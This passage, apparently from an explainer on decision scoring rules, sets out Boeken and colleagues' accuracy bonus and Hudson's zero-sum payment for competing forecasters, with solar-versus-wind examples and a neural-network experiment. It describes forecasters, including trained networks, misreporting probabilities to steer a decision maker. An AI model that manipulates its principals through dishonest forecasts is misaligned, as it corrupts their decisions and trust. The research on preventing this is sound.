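Shares require the decision maker to define and measure what they want. This is easy for a company that wants profit but harder for a hospital or a government. Hudson points out that paying in proportion to the decision maker's utility can also fail if the outcome changes their preferences or their ability to report them honestly.

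### Adding a small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues show how to recover a full forecast for the chosen action when the decision maker knows that no two actions are nearly equal in value. Let U be the decision maker's utility and S′ a strictly proper score for the chosen action, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the expected utilities of any two actions always differ by more than Δ, the forecaster can receive

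U + Δ × S′

A forecaster who steers the decision maker to a worse action loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy. The forecaster therefore wants the best action to be chosen and wants to forecast its outcome correctly. This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because that result allows for beliefs under which two actions are almost equally good.

For solar and wind, with U equal to 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss, the gap is 2/5 − 1/3, or about 0.067, so Δ could be 0.06. With the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an error of ten percentage points in the wind forecast then reduces the forecaster's bonus by 0.0006, or $6 if one unit of utility is worth $10,000 to the forecaster. The bonus is small because it has to stay below the gap between the closest pair of actions, and a company that doesn't yet know which energy source is better will rarely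 know the size of that gap. Boeken and colleagues suggest using the method for a single high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a payment for two or more forecasters that needs neither a random draw nor a measure of the decision maker's utility. He has AI systems in mind, and notes that training them with very small action probabilities would require very large amounts of data. Each forecaster receives their own score for the action taken minus the average score of the others. When they all report the same correct forecast, each gets zero whichever action the decision maker takes. A more predictable action raises all their scores equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

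The decision maker can take the most favourable forecast for each action and choose the action that looks best. Suppose two forecasters both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. If one reports 1/5 for wind to steer the company to solar, the other can report 2/5. The company then chooses wind, and under the quadratic score the liar expects to lose 0.08 to the honest forecaster. If one instead reports 3/5 for solar, the company chooses solar, and the liar expects to lose 0.14 to a rival who reports 1/3.

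Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasters report honestly on that action. They have no strict incentive to be honest about the other actions, but a rival can exploit a large error. If one forecaster claims that solar has no chance of a profit, the other can report 41% to get solar chosen and expect to win 0.21. A rival can't do this against a solar forecast between about 27% and 40%, so the company learns roughly how bad solar is. Hudson also proves that among payments that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this zero-sum form gives these incentives.

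A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for some of the rejected actions can randomize among the actions that seem acceptable and give the rest a probability of zero. Under mild conditions on the random choice, forecasters are then honest about every action that might be taken, and the decision maker doesn't have to risk a catastrophe. Another option is to choose an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. This gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every action, and in equilibrium the decision maker never takes a bad one. But the slightest error by any forecaster would make the choice essentially arbitrary.

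These results assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them is wrong, an informed forecaster is in the same position as the last trader in a voided market, with the rival's report in place of the standing forecast. Suppose the company averages two forecasts, and the mistaken forecaster gives solar 50% and wind 40%. The informed forecaster knows that solar has a 20% chance and agrees about wind. If both report honestly, the averages are 35% for solar and 40% for wind, so the company chooses wind and the informed forecaster earns nothing. By falsely reporting 20% for wind, the informed forecaster can get solar chosen and expect to earn 0.18. Using the most favourable forecast instead of the average would not help the company, because it would choose solar based on the mistaken forecaster's 50%.

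Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training procedure let the networks learn how their forecasts would affect the decision. Networks trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about whichever action was chosen, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and utility both continued to rise. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it, and did so faster when the competing forecasts came from two randomly altered versions of the same network than when they came from identical copies.

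The altered versions sometimes disagreed, which is mild evidence that the method works despite some differences in information. But they were versions of one network with the same training, rather than rivals with separate knowledge. The simulated decision maker also chose actions at random, favoring those that looked better, so the main experiments don't test the deterministic choice that zero-sum scoring is meant to allow.
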